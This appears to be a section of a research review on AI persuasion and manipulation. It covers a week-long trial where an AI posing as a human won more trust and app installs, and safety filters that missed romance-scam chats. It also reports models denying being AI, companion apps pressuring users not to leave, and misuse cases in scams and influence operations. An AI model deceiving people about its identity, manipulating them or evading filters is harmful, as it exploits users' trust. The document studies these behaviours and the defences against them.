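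The agenda began with light topics, such as food and hobbies, and moved to more personal ones. On the fourth day the persona was ill, which gave the participant a reason to show concern. This progression resembles the gradual exchange of confidences that Aron and colleagues used to make strangers feel close. Remembering earlier conversations and asking about someone's wellbeing also suggest goodwill, one of the three foundations of trust in Mayer and colleagues' model.

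At the end of the week, the 22 people who finished rated both partners. The AI scored higher on overall trust (p = 0.007), on emotional trust, such as being able to confide in the partner (p = 0.004), and on feelings of connection (p = 0.020). It also scored higher on reliability and on a scale of trust in online conversations, but those differences could be due to chance (p = 0.076 and 0.085). The clearest differences were in what McAllister called trust based on feeling. The overall trust score partly measures how pleasant the company was, since it includes questions such as whether the chats made the participant feel less lonely.

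On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. About 10 of 22 participants (46%) complied when the AI asked, and about 4 (18%) complied when a human partner asked.

Some participants wondered during the week whether the AI was human, usually because it knew so much. Nearly all of them decided it was, and they accepted simple excuses when it forgot a name or introduced itself twice. Levine's truth-default theory predicts this readiness to believe. When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants picked the right one, whereas guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, and it also suggests that people could have noticed the signs if they had a reason to look for them.

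### How much the trial supports

The difference in compliance is less certain than the difference in trust. Gressel and colleagues call it significant but report no statistical test. Because the same people met both partners, the strength of the evidence depends on how many installed both apps. If all four who followed the human's request also followed the AI's, an exact test gives p = 0.03. If even one of them did not, p is between 0.07 and 0.18. The true difference could be large, small or possibly zero.

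The requests also differed. The human partners recommended a puzzle app and the AI recommended a productivity app, each with its own pretext. The AI's persona had prepared for its request two days earlier by mentioning that it was helping a friend improve the app. Some participants may simply have found a productivity app more useful.

Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, for reasons the researchers say were unrelated to the study. The results therefore describe people who were willing to chat with two strangers every day for a week. Unlike a stranger who makes contact through a wrong number, both partners also introduced themselves as part of the study team, so participants had good reason to think that any app the partners recommended was safe.

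The human partners were university staff with six hours of training and no experience of fraud, and Gressel and colleagues accept that real scammers would probably do better. Ashraf nevertheless cites the 46% and 18% figures as direct evidence that AI already outperforms human operators at building trust and obtaining compliance, which is a stronger claim than this comparison supports.

Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI and the rest to the human. They may have written to the AI more because they liked it more, or liked it more because it was always available. The debating experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues had a similar problem, as coached experts matched the AI once it had to write at human speed and length. Gressel's agent already wrote short messages with delays of minutes, so any advantage in volume came from the number of exchanges. A trial that gave both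 partners the same number of messages would show whether the AI was better company or just more available.

Neither the AI nor the human partner used a fixed script. Both improvised within an agenda for the week. The AI could respond to what each person wrote, but its main emotional event, the illness, came on the same day for everyone. The trial therefore compares an AI with humans, but it does not compare adaptation with a script.

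### Filters that look for the wrong thing

The team then tested three tools that developers use to screen conversations for harmful content. Sending real victims' messages to outside companies would have been unethical, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 week-long conversations covering the first two stages of the fraud. Experts on romance-baiting checked 40% of them. The team also generated other scams and ordinary chats for comparison. They counted a conversation as flagged if any message in it set off the filter.

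| Conversations flagged | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Google Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online shopping scams | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The filters flagged a few of the romance-baiting conversations, but the study's headline detection rate was zero because the researchers found that every flag was a mistake. In one case, OpenAI's tool had classified an affectionate joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

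OpenAI's and Google's tools missed all three kinds of fraud, which is unsurprising because they mainly look for abusive language. Llama Guard 3, a Meta filter, caught nearly all the tax scams, even though a language model had written those conversations too. This supports the explanation that filters miss romance-baiting because its early stages contain only friendly talk, rather than because the wording varies.

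A second safeguard, that models admit to being an AI when asked, also failed. The researchers gave the agent's persona to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and asked each one 100 times, in five different ways, whether it was an AI. None of them admitted it. The models were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Closeness without adaptation

An AI may not need to respond to people to make them feel close to it. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) adapted Aron's exchange of personal questions into a 15-minute online task for 492 German students. After answering each question, the student read a partner's answer to it. The partners' answers were fixed scripts that the researchers had collected in advance, some from other students and some from PaLM 2,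 a Google language model that had invented six student characters.

When students believed that their partner was human and the questions were personal, they felt closer to the AI's characters (4.5 on a nine-point scale) than to the real students (3.9). With small talk, they felt slightly closer to the real students, although that difference could be chance. The AI's answers to the personal questions contained more words about the self, emotions and relationships, and students felt closer to partners who used more of them. Students who were told that their partner was an AI felt less close to it, but their closeness still rose during the conversation.

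The effect was modest (p = 0.028), and the human answers came from just six students, who had about 90 seconds per answer. But it raises the possibility that Gressel's participants warmed to the AI because it confided more, rather than because it understood them well. Kleinert and colleagues also planned to measure trust with a game played for real money, but they dropped that analysis because 47% of participants handed over the maximum, which left too little variation to compare the groups.

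### A month of daily conversation

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial that tested warmth directly. It randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of five versions of Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity as it wrote to produce versions ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user.

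In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Attachment followed a different pattern. People were 6 points sadder when conversations ended with a warm version than with a cold one, and this sadness grew over the month. About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who talk to a warm version instead of a cold one, one more will show this pattern.

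A very warm version did worse than a moderately warm one on both liking and attachment. Participants generally felt less understood over the weeks, and the warm versions brought no measurable benefit to their mental health or social lives. Gressel's trial lasted only a week, so its AI partner may still have been a novelty. Over the months that a real romance scam can take, people might like such a partner less but find it harder to leave. Nobody has tested which change would matter more when the partner asks for money.

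Kirk and colleagues also varied whether the model could use the person's earlier conversations. Among these longer studies, this comes closest to a test of adaptation, because a model with that history can fit its replies to what it has learned about someone. Participants noticed the difference, rating the AI's memory of them at 84 out of 100 with the history and 33 without it. But the history did not make the AI more likeable or engaging, and had few effects on attachment. Warm versions seemed more personalised even without the history. An agent may therefore seem to know someone largely because it is friendly, even if it knows little about them. However, the models had no hidden aim, and a persuader might make better use of the same information.

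People differ in how strongly they respond to companion chatbots. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. The two groups ended with similar social health and relationships. Within the chatbot group, people who wanted company more tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported that it had affected their relationships more. The study did not randomise how much people wanted company, so it can't establish cause. Scammers look for this desire for company when they screen targets.

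Trust also has sources other than warmth. *GROW* (2026) studied students who used an AI coach to work towards their goals, and found that their trust grew with repeated use. It depended less on moments of empathy than on whether the coach kept track of what they were working on and made clear what it could not do. A scammer can imitate the tracking but cannot be honest about such limits.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

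In one study of political persuasion, by contrast, weeks of covert persuasion had little effect. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used the unmodified chatbot. The third did too, and then had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

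Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make its users debate politics.

The covert chatbot could argue about economic policy only when a user raised it, and people don't often ask a chatbot about that. The average effect therefore doesn't show whether its arguments were weak or just rare. The average would have been the same if the subject had come up with only about one user in ten and each of those users had moved as far as people did after the open conversation. The distinction matters little to someone trying to influence an election, because a lack of opportunity also limits their influence,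 but it would matter for an agent that could raise the subject itself.

The researchers probably measured the open conversation's effect soon afterwards, and such effects fade. In the 2025 political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. At that rate, an effect of 21 points would shrink to 8 or 9, still far more than eight weeks of covert argument achieved.

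### Why the two results can both hold

The romance trial and the political experiment measured different things. Gressel's participants judged a new acquaintance they had no earlier opinion of, while the chatbot in Velez's experiment argued against a view participants already held, and people can like a conversation partner without adopting that partner's politics.

A person may also install an app without changing their beliefs, as a favour, out of curiosity or to avoid seeming rude. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The political result is therefore weak evidence that long-running scams are harmless, and the app result is equally weak evidence that a friendly chatbot could change someone's vote.

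Gressel's agent hid that it was an AI, but it openly asked every participant who finished to install an app. Velez's chatbot hid its aim, though its users knew they were talking to a machine. In this respect, the request to install an app resembles the open political conversation more than the covert one. Both results would make sense if people often respond to a direct request or argument but barely notice occasional nudges on a subject they weren't thinking about.

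The days of friendship may not have been necessary. In an online experiment reported in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund cut the share of people choosing the better one by almost 30 percentage points. It was just as persuasive when the researchers presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed the bank's interest in the sale. Human advisers with a financial incentive also swayed people, but less. So an AI can steer some financial choices without building a relationship first, although choosing a virtual fund is very different from investing one's savings.

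Scammers presumably spend weeks on friendship because they ask for much more, and because the time lets them discard people who won't pay. Neither the interviews nor the trial can separate these reasons, since no participant received the request on the first day. A better trial would randomize the day of the request and include a partner that follows the same agenda with fixed messages. If people complied as often on the first day as on the seventh, the week of trust-building would have had no effect on compliance. If compliance rose equally over the week for both kinds of partner, time and friendliness would explain the result, and a script could exploit them as well as an adaptive agent.

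## Manipulation found in products and in recorded misuse

Criminals use language models in frauds like the one simulated in the romance trial, and some companies sell chatbots that put pressure on their users. In most recorded misuse, the AI translates or writes messages, while people or a fixed plan determine what to try next. A few recent operations have let the AI hold the conversation itself. Nobody has published evidence on whether its choice of tactics worked better than a script would have.

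### Where the records come from

Most of the records come from the companies that make the models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google look for misuse of their own services, ban the accounts and publish selected cases. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. The companies can see what an operator asked a model to do, which is unusually direct evidence. They usually can't see what happens to the material once the operator copies it to another platform.

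Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, presents its cases as the most notable and novel ones rather than as typical misuse, so it probably overstates how much misuse is autonomous. There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because AI companies can't see operators who run downloadable models on their own machines. In one case from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user's later status reports suggested that the campaign went ahead without ChatGPT, and described the use of locally run models, especially Chinese ones, in such work.

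The AI's role varied widely in the cases that OpenAI and Anthropic described in 2026. These seven cover the range:

| Operation | What the AI did | Who chose the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Fake service for recovering stolen money | Mostly translated; also wrote messages and forged documents | People |
| Fake dating agency in Indonesia | Ran the first chat, then wrote and translated messages | People, after the first chat |
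| Network of dating apps | Held conversations by itself | A fixed sequence of stages, with the AI wording each reply |
| Recruitment of informants in Syria | Drafted and translated messages, and gave advice during conversations | A person, with the AI's advice |
| Impersonation of an Iranian activist | Held live conversations | Apparently the AI, under standing instructions |
| Network of fake local news sites | Wrote and rewrote articles | A fixed production process |
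| Comments on American data centres and tariffs | Wrote comments and drew cartoons | People |

### Scams

OpenAI finds that in most scams, with or without AI, the scammer makes contact, stirs up an emotion and then extracts money. The fake dating agency, which very likely operated from Cambodia, made contact through social-media advertisements aimed at Indonesian men with expensive tastes. A link led to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist, asked what kind of relationship the man wanted and sent him on to Telegram. There, human staff took over most of the work, using ChatGPT to write and translate their messages, along with some automation. OpenAI calls this mix of manual and automated use unusual.

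Staff then pressed the victim to pay for a series of tasks, each more expensive than the last. This resembles the step-by-step compliance that Freedman and Fraser studied, but the order of the steps came from the gang's business plan. Judging by their own notes, the scammers were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify either claim. OpenAI thinks the targeted advertisements did much to bring victims in. If so, the choice of audience was at least as important as anything the chatbot wrote.

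The recovery scam targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. The scammers posed as law firms and an FBI unit, and offered to get the money back for a fee. They used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages, but also to produce fake bar membership cards and confidentiality agreements that discouraged victims from seeking help elsewhere. A forged card is an appeal to authority that doesn't need to be adapted to each victim. The FBI has issued a public alert warning that the scam particularly targets older people.

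Earlier reports show much the same pattern. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a romance-baiting network in Cambodia that used the model to translate and to write comments. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks, probably in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used it for scripts, impersonation, translation and engaging with victims. Workers in the scam-compound interviews also described using ChatGPT daily for these kinds of tasks.

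A studio in China ran a network of more than 20 dating apps and advertised the people on them as real, but about three in four profiles were AI personas running on Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 personas, at least 25,000 people talking to them and about 2.36 million messages from the model. That is an average of up to 94 messages per person, or nearly seven a day. Users paid for more messages once they had used up their allowance, so the studio made money by keeping them talking.

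The remaining profiles belonged to paid workers, who made the video calls that an AI persona could not, which helped convince users that the apps were genuine. A smaller model suggested three replies at a time to the workers, who tapped one.

The personas could respond to whatever a user wrote, but they followed conversational stages that the studio had set in advance. The agent in the week-long romance trial had a similar design. The studio's software also tracked users who had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot. Anthropic does not report whether the personas then treated those users differently, so it is unclear whether the system adapted its tactics to suspicion. It also does not report how much anyone spent.

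Anthropic also found a few conversations in which users had disclosed serious illness or acute distress. The model identified the harm in its written reasoning but stayed in character. The studio's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing product, and no single exchange revealed the payments or the deception.

Anthropic compares the network to a smaller case from 2025, a Telegram bot that wrote dating messages for other scammers to send. In about a year, the recorded use of AI in romance fraud went from drafting messages for people to holding thousands of conversations without them. But two cases are too few to establish a trend, and Anthropic considers the newer one remarkable for its scale rather than for any new technique.

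### Influence operations

Covert political campaigns mostly use AI to produce text in bulk. Of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's 2026 report, only one involved a model holding live conversations. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. It sometimes tailored a story to different groups by having it rewritten with opposite political slants. A Kenyan operator ordered political posts in batches of 50 and used the same template to advertise shops.

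Anthropic rates the reach of such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, from one (a single community on a single platform) to six. The Kenyan posts scored one and the French network two. The highest score in the report, four, went to a Russian-run operation whose material aired daily on a radio station in the Central African Republic. The station gave the operation its reach, and listeners had no way to reply. The campaigns against American data centres and tariffs in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) scored one, and most of their posts drew little or no response.

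The quality of the text seems to have mattered less than which account posted it. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that within one batch of AI-written posts, some received tens of thousands of views and others almost none. It attributes the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts.

Of these cases, only the impersonation of the activist involved live conversation. Operators whom Anthropic links to an exiled Iranian opposition group had an AI agent read about 8,400 of the activist's Telegram posts to copy his style, and then talk politics with his contacts inside Iran. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise an AI was involved. The agent didn't have to build trust because the contacts already trusted the activist.

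The operators also used about 52,000 archived messages to draw up psychological profiles of dozens of people. An adaptive agent could have used these profiles to choose its arguments, but Anthropic does not describe which arguments the agent used on whom, or whether any worked. At least some of the activity was scripted, since the impersonating accounts sent the same invented headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

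The Syrian case is the clearest record of an AI adapting its tactics to the person being persuaded, although a human operator was in charge. The operator, who spoke no Arabic, wanted informants on Uyghur units in the Syrian army. Anthropic suspects, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security. Claude helped identify people who were under financial stress or separated from their families, drafted approaches in the local dialect, translated the replies and advised the operator during each conversation. It refused several other requests, including one for help with covert interrogation. The report does not establish whether anyone agreed to inform.

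Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an earlier case, in which a commercial service let the AI decide when its fake social-media accounts should comment on, like or share other people's posts, based on each account's political persona. The rule behind those decisions was a policy in this report's sense, but it governed when to engage more than how to persuade.

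Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, found influence operators using AI for research, writing and translation, but no breakthrough in what they could do. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Google said in September it had not observed anyone successfully deploying interactive AI bots in a live influence campaign. Anthropic published the activist case that same month. Google's and Anthropic's accounts can both be right, because each company mainly sees misuse of its own models, and Anthropic did not show that the impersonation succeeded.

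### Why the records can't settle which tactics work

None of these reports documents an AI choosing a better tactic by itself after one failed. That may be because it rarely happens, or because investigators look for accounts to ban and don't analyse conversations turn by turn. Most recorded misuse is still scripted or run by people, but nobody can give a reliable percentage because an unknown number of operations go undetected.

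They also cannot show how much money a tactic earned. The figures for losses usually come from the scammers, who may exaggerate to impress their managers. Even a verified loss would not show what the AI contributed, since the same gang might have taken as much with human translators and a good script.

Records from the dating-app network could provide better evidence. Its operators mixed AI personas and real workers in the same feed, so investigators could compare how much users spent on each. The comparison would be imperfect because the workers also made video calls and users chose whom to talk to. If the operators had assigned some users to personas with fixed replies, the records could also show whether responding to what users said increased their spending. Investigators who obtain such records could publish the totals without identifying any victims.

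### Phishing emails with a comparison group

Phishing, which uses a deceptive message to get someone to click a link or hand over information, is the only form of AI fraud that researchers have compared with both human attempts and a control group. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent emails to 101 participants in four groups. In the control group, which received ordinary phishing emails, 12% clicked the link. Emails by human experts got 54% to click, as did emails that an AI system wrote on its own after searching for public information about each person. When a person checked and corrected the AI's work, the figure was 56%.

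With about 25 people in each group, the gap between the ordinary emails and the AI's is too large to be due to chance. The tie between the AI and the experts is much less certain, because either could really have been more than 25 percentage points ahead. The experiment tested a single tailored email, so it doesn't show how well an AI would have handled a suspicious reply. It also measured clicks, which are only the first step towards a loss.

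Heiding also worked with Reuters on a 2025 test in which 108 older volunteers received emails written by popular chatbots, and about 11% clicked. The result shows that such emails can work on older readers, but not that AI made them more effective, because no group received emails written by people. The much higher rate in the 2024 experiment can't serve as a comparison, since the participants and emails were different.

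Real attackers are automating the same preparatory work. According to the Google Threat Intelligence Group, they ask models to identify who works in a company's finance or personnel department, which helps them write more convincing emails to particular employees. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI-driven system registered web domains, sent phishing emails and watched for victims who fell for them. The human operator intervened mostly to refine the system's instructions. In both cases the AI saved labour before and after the message, and neither account describes the AI arguing with a doubtful recipient.

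### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Manipulation by a product is easier to study than manipulation by criminals, because anyone can open an account. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined six popular apps that offer an AI friend or partner. They had a language model play the user, chat for a while and then say goodbye, 200 times in each app. In 37% of cases, the companion answered with emotional pressure. Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon or would miss something, or that the companion would suffer. Others ignored the goodbye.

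One of the six apps, a wellbeing service, never did this, so the behaviour is avoidable. The audit can't show what caused it in the other five. A company might have written it into the app's instructions, or it might have emerged from training on user approval, which has produced manipulation in simulations.

In experiments with 3,300 American adults, the researchers then found that the manipulative farewells increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times compared with an ordinary farewell. People stayed out of curiosity or annoyance more than enjoyment. Few people write much after a normal goodbye, so even a 14-fold increase can mean only a handful of extra messages. The same farewells also made people more likely to feel manipulated and to say that they would leave the app, especially when the companion was needy or controlling. A company that tracked only message counts might not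 notice that it was losing users.

These tactics respond to what the user does only in a very simple way. A fixed rule that answers every goodbye with a hint of unfinished news would work without any knowledge of the user. The strongest measured case of a harmful tactic in a consumer product therefore doesn't depend on adaptation.

### Persuasion that nobody asked for

General-purpose chatbots also use persuasive techniques when people only want information or advice. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) turned 40 Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge into opening questions. A simulated user then followed up in one of 15 styles, such as arguing or venting. They tested five models with and without an instruction to be persuasive, for a total of 6,000 conversations. Without that instruction, 7,654 of the models' 7,657 replies contained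 at least one technique from a list of 40.

That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the most common technique was the logical appeal, which appeared in 69% of replies. An assistant that gives a reason for its advice will usually be counted as persuading. Framing, or presenting information in a way that favours one reading, came second at 34%. It is closer to what people worry about, but it can be innocent too. The audit therefore measures how often models persuade, not how often they manipulate.

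Of 372 popular Reddit comments on the same posts, 63% contained a technique. People appealed to negative emotions about 10 percentage points more often than the models did, and only people used threats. This comparison is also uncertain, because Reddit comments are often short and a longer reply has more room for a technique.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five language models tested, also did the labelling. Two human annotators had first labelled 53 AI replies to check its work. They agreed well overall (a kappa of 0.85), but less well when each technique counted equally (0.60), which suggests the labels for rare techniques are less reliable.

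The mix of techniques hardly changed across the 15 user styles, although models offered more encouragement to users who were venting. The mix changed much more with the subject. Encouragement appeared in 53% of replies about mental health, compared with 20% overall. Sabour and colleagues' manipulative agents had also fitted their tactics to the topic. When not told how to adapt, models seem to adjust more readily to the topic of a conversation than to how the other person is reacting. But the 15 user styles were simulated, and real people might have drawn out more variation.

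### Advertising inside an answer

Advertising gives companies a reason to make chatbots persuasive. Brian Jay Tang and Kang Shin, computer scientists at the University of Michigan, tested the effects of including advertisements in a chatbot's advice and describe the results in Inside Retail. They gave 179 people everyday tasks and one of three chatbots: an ordinary one, one that worked product recommendations into its answers without saying so, and one that labelled the recommendations as sponsored. For example, someone who asked for a diet plan might get a suggestion to use a particular calorie-counting app. Participants did not know that the study was about advertising.

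Many participants said the chatbot had influenced their decisions, and some said they had left the decision entirely to it. The advertisements made the chatbot 3% to 4% worse at many tasks, but numerous users preferred the versions with advertisements and found them friendlier and more helpful. Even when the advertisements were labelled, half of the people who saw them did not notice any advertising language.

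Hiding a paid recommendation in what looks like neutral advice fits this report's definition of manipulation well, because users can't allow for a motive they don't know about. In terms of Friestad and Wright's persuasion knowledge model, the chatbot's conversational manner seems to have kept some people from recognising the sales pitch, even when it was labelled.

The evidence about influence is weaker than the evidence about recognition because it rests largely on participants' self-reports, with only about 60 people for each chatbot. The system chose products to suit the conversation, but the researchers did not compare this with showing everyone the same product, so the results don't show whether the tailoring mattered.

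The covert version was also a research prototype. Microsoft began showing advertisements in its chatbot in 2023, and Google and OpenAI have since experimented with them. OpenAI has said it will not let advertisers change ChatGPT's answers.

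## What protects people, and whether it works against adaptive agents

Every protection relies on an assumption about the persuader, for example that it repeats itself, obeys the law or loses its influence once people know its aim. An agent that varies its wording and tactics breaks only some of these assumptions. Researchers have mostly tested each protection against a single persuader, without comparing a script with an adaptive agent, so judging whether a protection works against adaptive agents depends largely on which assumption it relies on.

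### Labels that identify an AI

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which became applicable on 2 August 2026, requires chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking with an AI. In the week before that date, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this kind of disclosure on 1,500 British adults, who each discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. One group saw no disclosure. A second saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated. A third saw the label plus the chatbot's aim and instructions, including the instruction to hide that aim.

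Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no label and by 13.1 points with the label. The researchers could rule out an effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Participants noticed the label, since 98% of those shown it remembered it afterwards. But at least 98% of people in every group, including the one with no label, said they had been talking to an AI, so the label gave them almost no new information.

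Labels on written messages have done no better. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which about 95% of participants believed the labels, but the labels did not significantly change how persuasive the messages were. Labels may affect people's opinion of the source more than their decisions. An earlier survey, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), describes an experiment in which people rated an adviser as less competent after learning it was an AI but were just as willing to use its advice. Other experiments in the survey found labelled arguments less persuasive.

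An AI label should matter more when the deception is about identity. In the week-long romance trial, nearly everyone thought the AI was a person, and the students in Kleinert's experiment felt less close to a partner they believed was an AI. But fraudsters have no reason to add the label, and the companies that do add it mostly run chatbots that people already recognise as AI.

### Disclosing the aim

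In the group that also saw the chatbot's aim and instructions, support rose by 6.3 points, half as much as in the other groups. These participants argued back more and thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot. The card they saw gave the aim, the method and the instruction to hide the aim together, so the experiment can't show which of these reduced the chatbot's effect.

The chatbot could answer sceptical replies, but its software had no information about which disclosure a participant had seen. The benefit therefore held against a persuader that could respond to doubt, at least in conversations of two to six turns. The experiment did not test a persuader that expected the disclosure, which might prepare an answer to it. The disclosure also needs an honest operator, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that such statements should be binding and open to audit.

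A general warning doesn't need the operator's cooperation. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that language models can be set up to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two studies with 3,208 Americans, warnings cut the change in people's views by 48%. Also telling participants which side the chatbot would argue for made no significant difference. The warnings did not significantly reduce general trust in AI, so people seem to have become wary of the conversation rather than of AI in general.

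The absolute reduction was modest, at 1.8 points out of 100 in the first study and a little over 3 in the second. No group had a neutral conversation for comparison. The chatbot usually argued against a participant's starting view, and people who begin near one end of a scale tend to drift towards the middle when they answer again. Some of the measured change may have been this drift, which a warning can't prevent, so the warning may have removed more than 48% of the true persuasion.

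Warnings did much less in a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book that they would receive. The researchers had randomly picked a fifth of the books as "sponsored".

| How the system promoted the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
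| Chatbot listed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The warning and labels lowered the share by 5.7 points, but this could be chance, because the published standard errors are consistent with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1. One likely reason there was no clear effect is that sponsored books weren't necessarily worse. People warned about political persuasion had an existing view to defend, whereas a reader who likes the sound of a book loses little by accepting a paid suggestion. Still, when the researchers later revealed which books they had promoted, about 5% of participants in each persuasion group changed their minds about keeping the book instead of taking a dollar.

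In the last row, hiding the attempt halved people's ability to spot it but also cut the chatbot's success by a third. An agent that adapts to avoid detection may therefore have to give up some influence, though the chatbot that hid its attempt still did much better here than neutral placement.

### Training people beforehand

Inoculation theory suggests preparing people before they meet a persuader. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tried this with a 15-minute game in which the player acts as a language model during its training. Players predict the next word in a text, then imitate example answers, and finally choose the reply that people would prefer. The game includes examples of manipulative language and shows how models use emotional appeals and personal details. A comparison group watched a video about the history of AI.

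The 274 participants then talked with one of three agents, all running on GPT-4o. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, another tried to get money for no particular cause, and the third recommended hotels, some marked as featured. The agents had facts about each participant and replied to their messages, so the agents were not following fixed scripts.

Players had 42% lower odds of being persuaded than the comparison group. If half of the comparison group had been persuaded, about 37% of the players would have been. The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and the true reduction in odds could be as small as 4% or as large as 65%. Participants also knew that no money would leave their accounts.

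The effect may not be specific to manipulation, because the game also made the honest charity appeal less successful. But Fan and colleagues point to signs of better judgement. Among people who agreed to pay, for example, players offered more than the comparison group did to the charity ($72 against $63) and less to the agent with no cause ($43 against $61). These averages come from small groups, and the game may have affected who agreed to pay. Higher scores on a test of AI literacy did not explain the players' resistance, so it is unclear why the game worked.

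This kind of training should work better against adaptive agents than teaching people a list of tactics, because understanding why a model sounds convincing doesn't depend on which appeal it uses next. But the trial tested people immediately after the game, and their resistance could fade.

### Warnings during the conversation

The largest reduction comes from an interface that points out manipulative tactics as they occur. Smith and colleagues tested their interface, DISARM, on 488 Americans who asked for advice from a chatbot that was secretly steering them towards a harmful belief. For 238 of them, a notice after the third reply said the chatbot could be manipulative. Tags then marked each manipulative reply as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking on a reply highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic and explained what hidden aim it might serve. A summary kept count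 across the conversation.

People with the interface moved 3.3 points out of 100 towards the harmful belief, compared with 15.3 for people without it. This test also comes closest to using an adaptive agent, because the chatbot chose a tactic before each reply based on the person's latest message and backed off when the person resisted. It could use each tactic at most three times.

The chatbot reported its chosen tactic to the interface, which a real manipulator won't do. The team had found that software could not reliably identify the tactics from the text alone. The trial therefore shows how much warnings can help when they are accurate. It also had no group that saw only the opening notice. If a general warning can halve persuasion by itself, the tags may have contributed less than the total effect suggests.

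Even with the tags, people went along without pushback in about 40% of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%. Smith and colleagues worry that an interface like theirs could make it seem safe to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot when people should leave.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings that did not rely on inside information. Its 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative techniques at ten fixed points. At one point, it warmly recommended a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than a neighbouring one. A separate language model checked each exchange, and an animated dog beside the chat barked when the model detected manipulation.

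Participants followed 71.7% of the manipulative suggestions when they had no protection and 53.7% when the dog warned them at the time. Those who also had to write a response to each warning followed 63.0%, so this brought no clear extra benefit. Briefing people about the techniques beforehand had no significant effect, although with about 30 people per group the experiment could easily have missed a modest one.

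The warnings changed what people did but didn't make them noticeably better at spotting manipulation. Four in five participants never flagged a manipulative message. The headset experiment also found a mismatch: learning about the sensors lowered people's ratings of the chatbot but didn't clearly change its effect on their opinions. Asking people whether they noticed the manipulation is therefore a poor way to test whether a protection worked.

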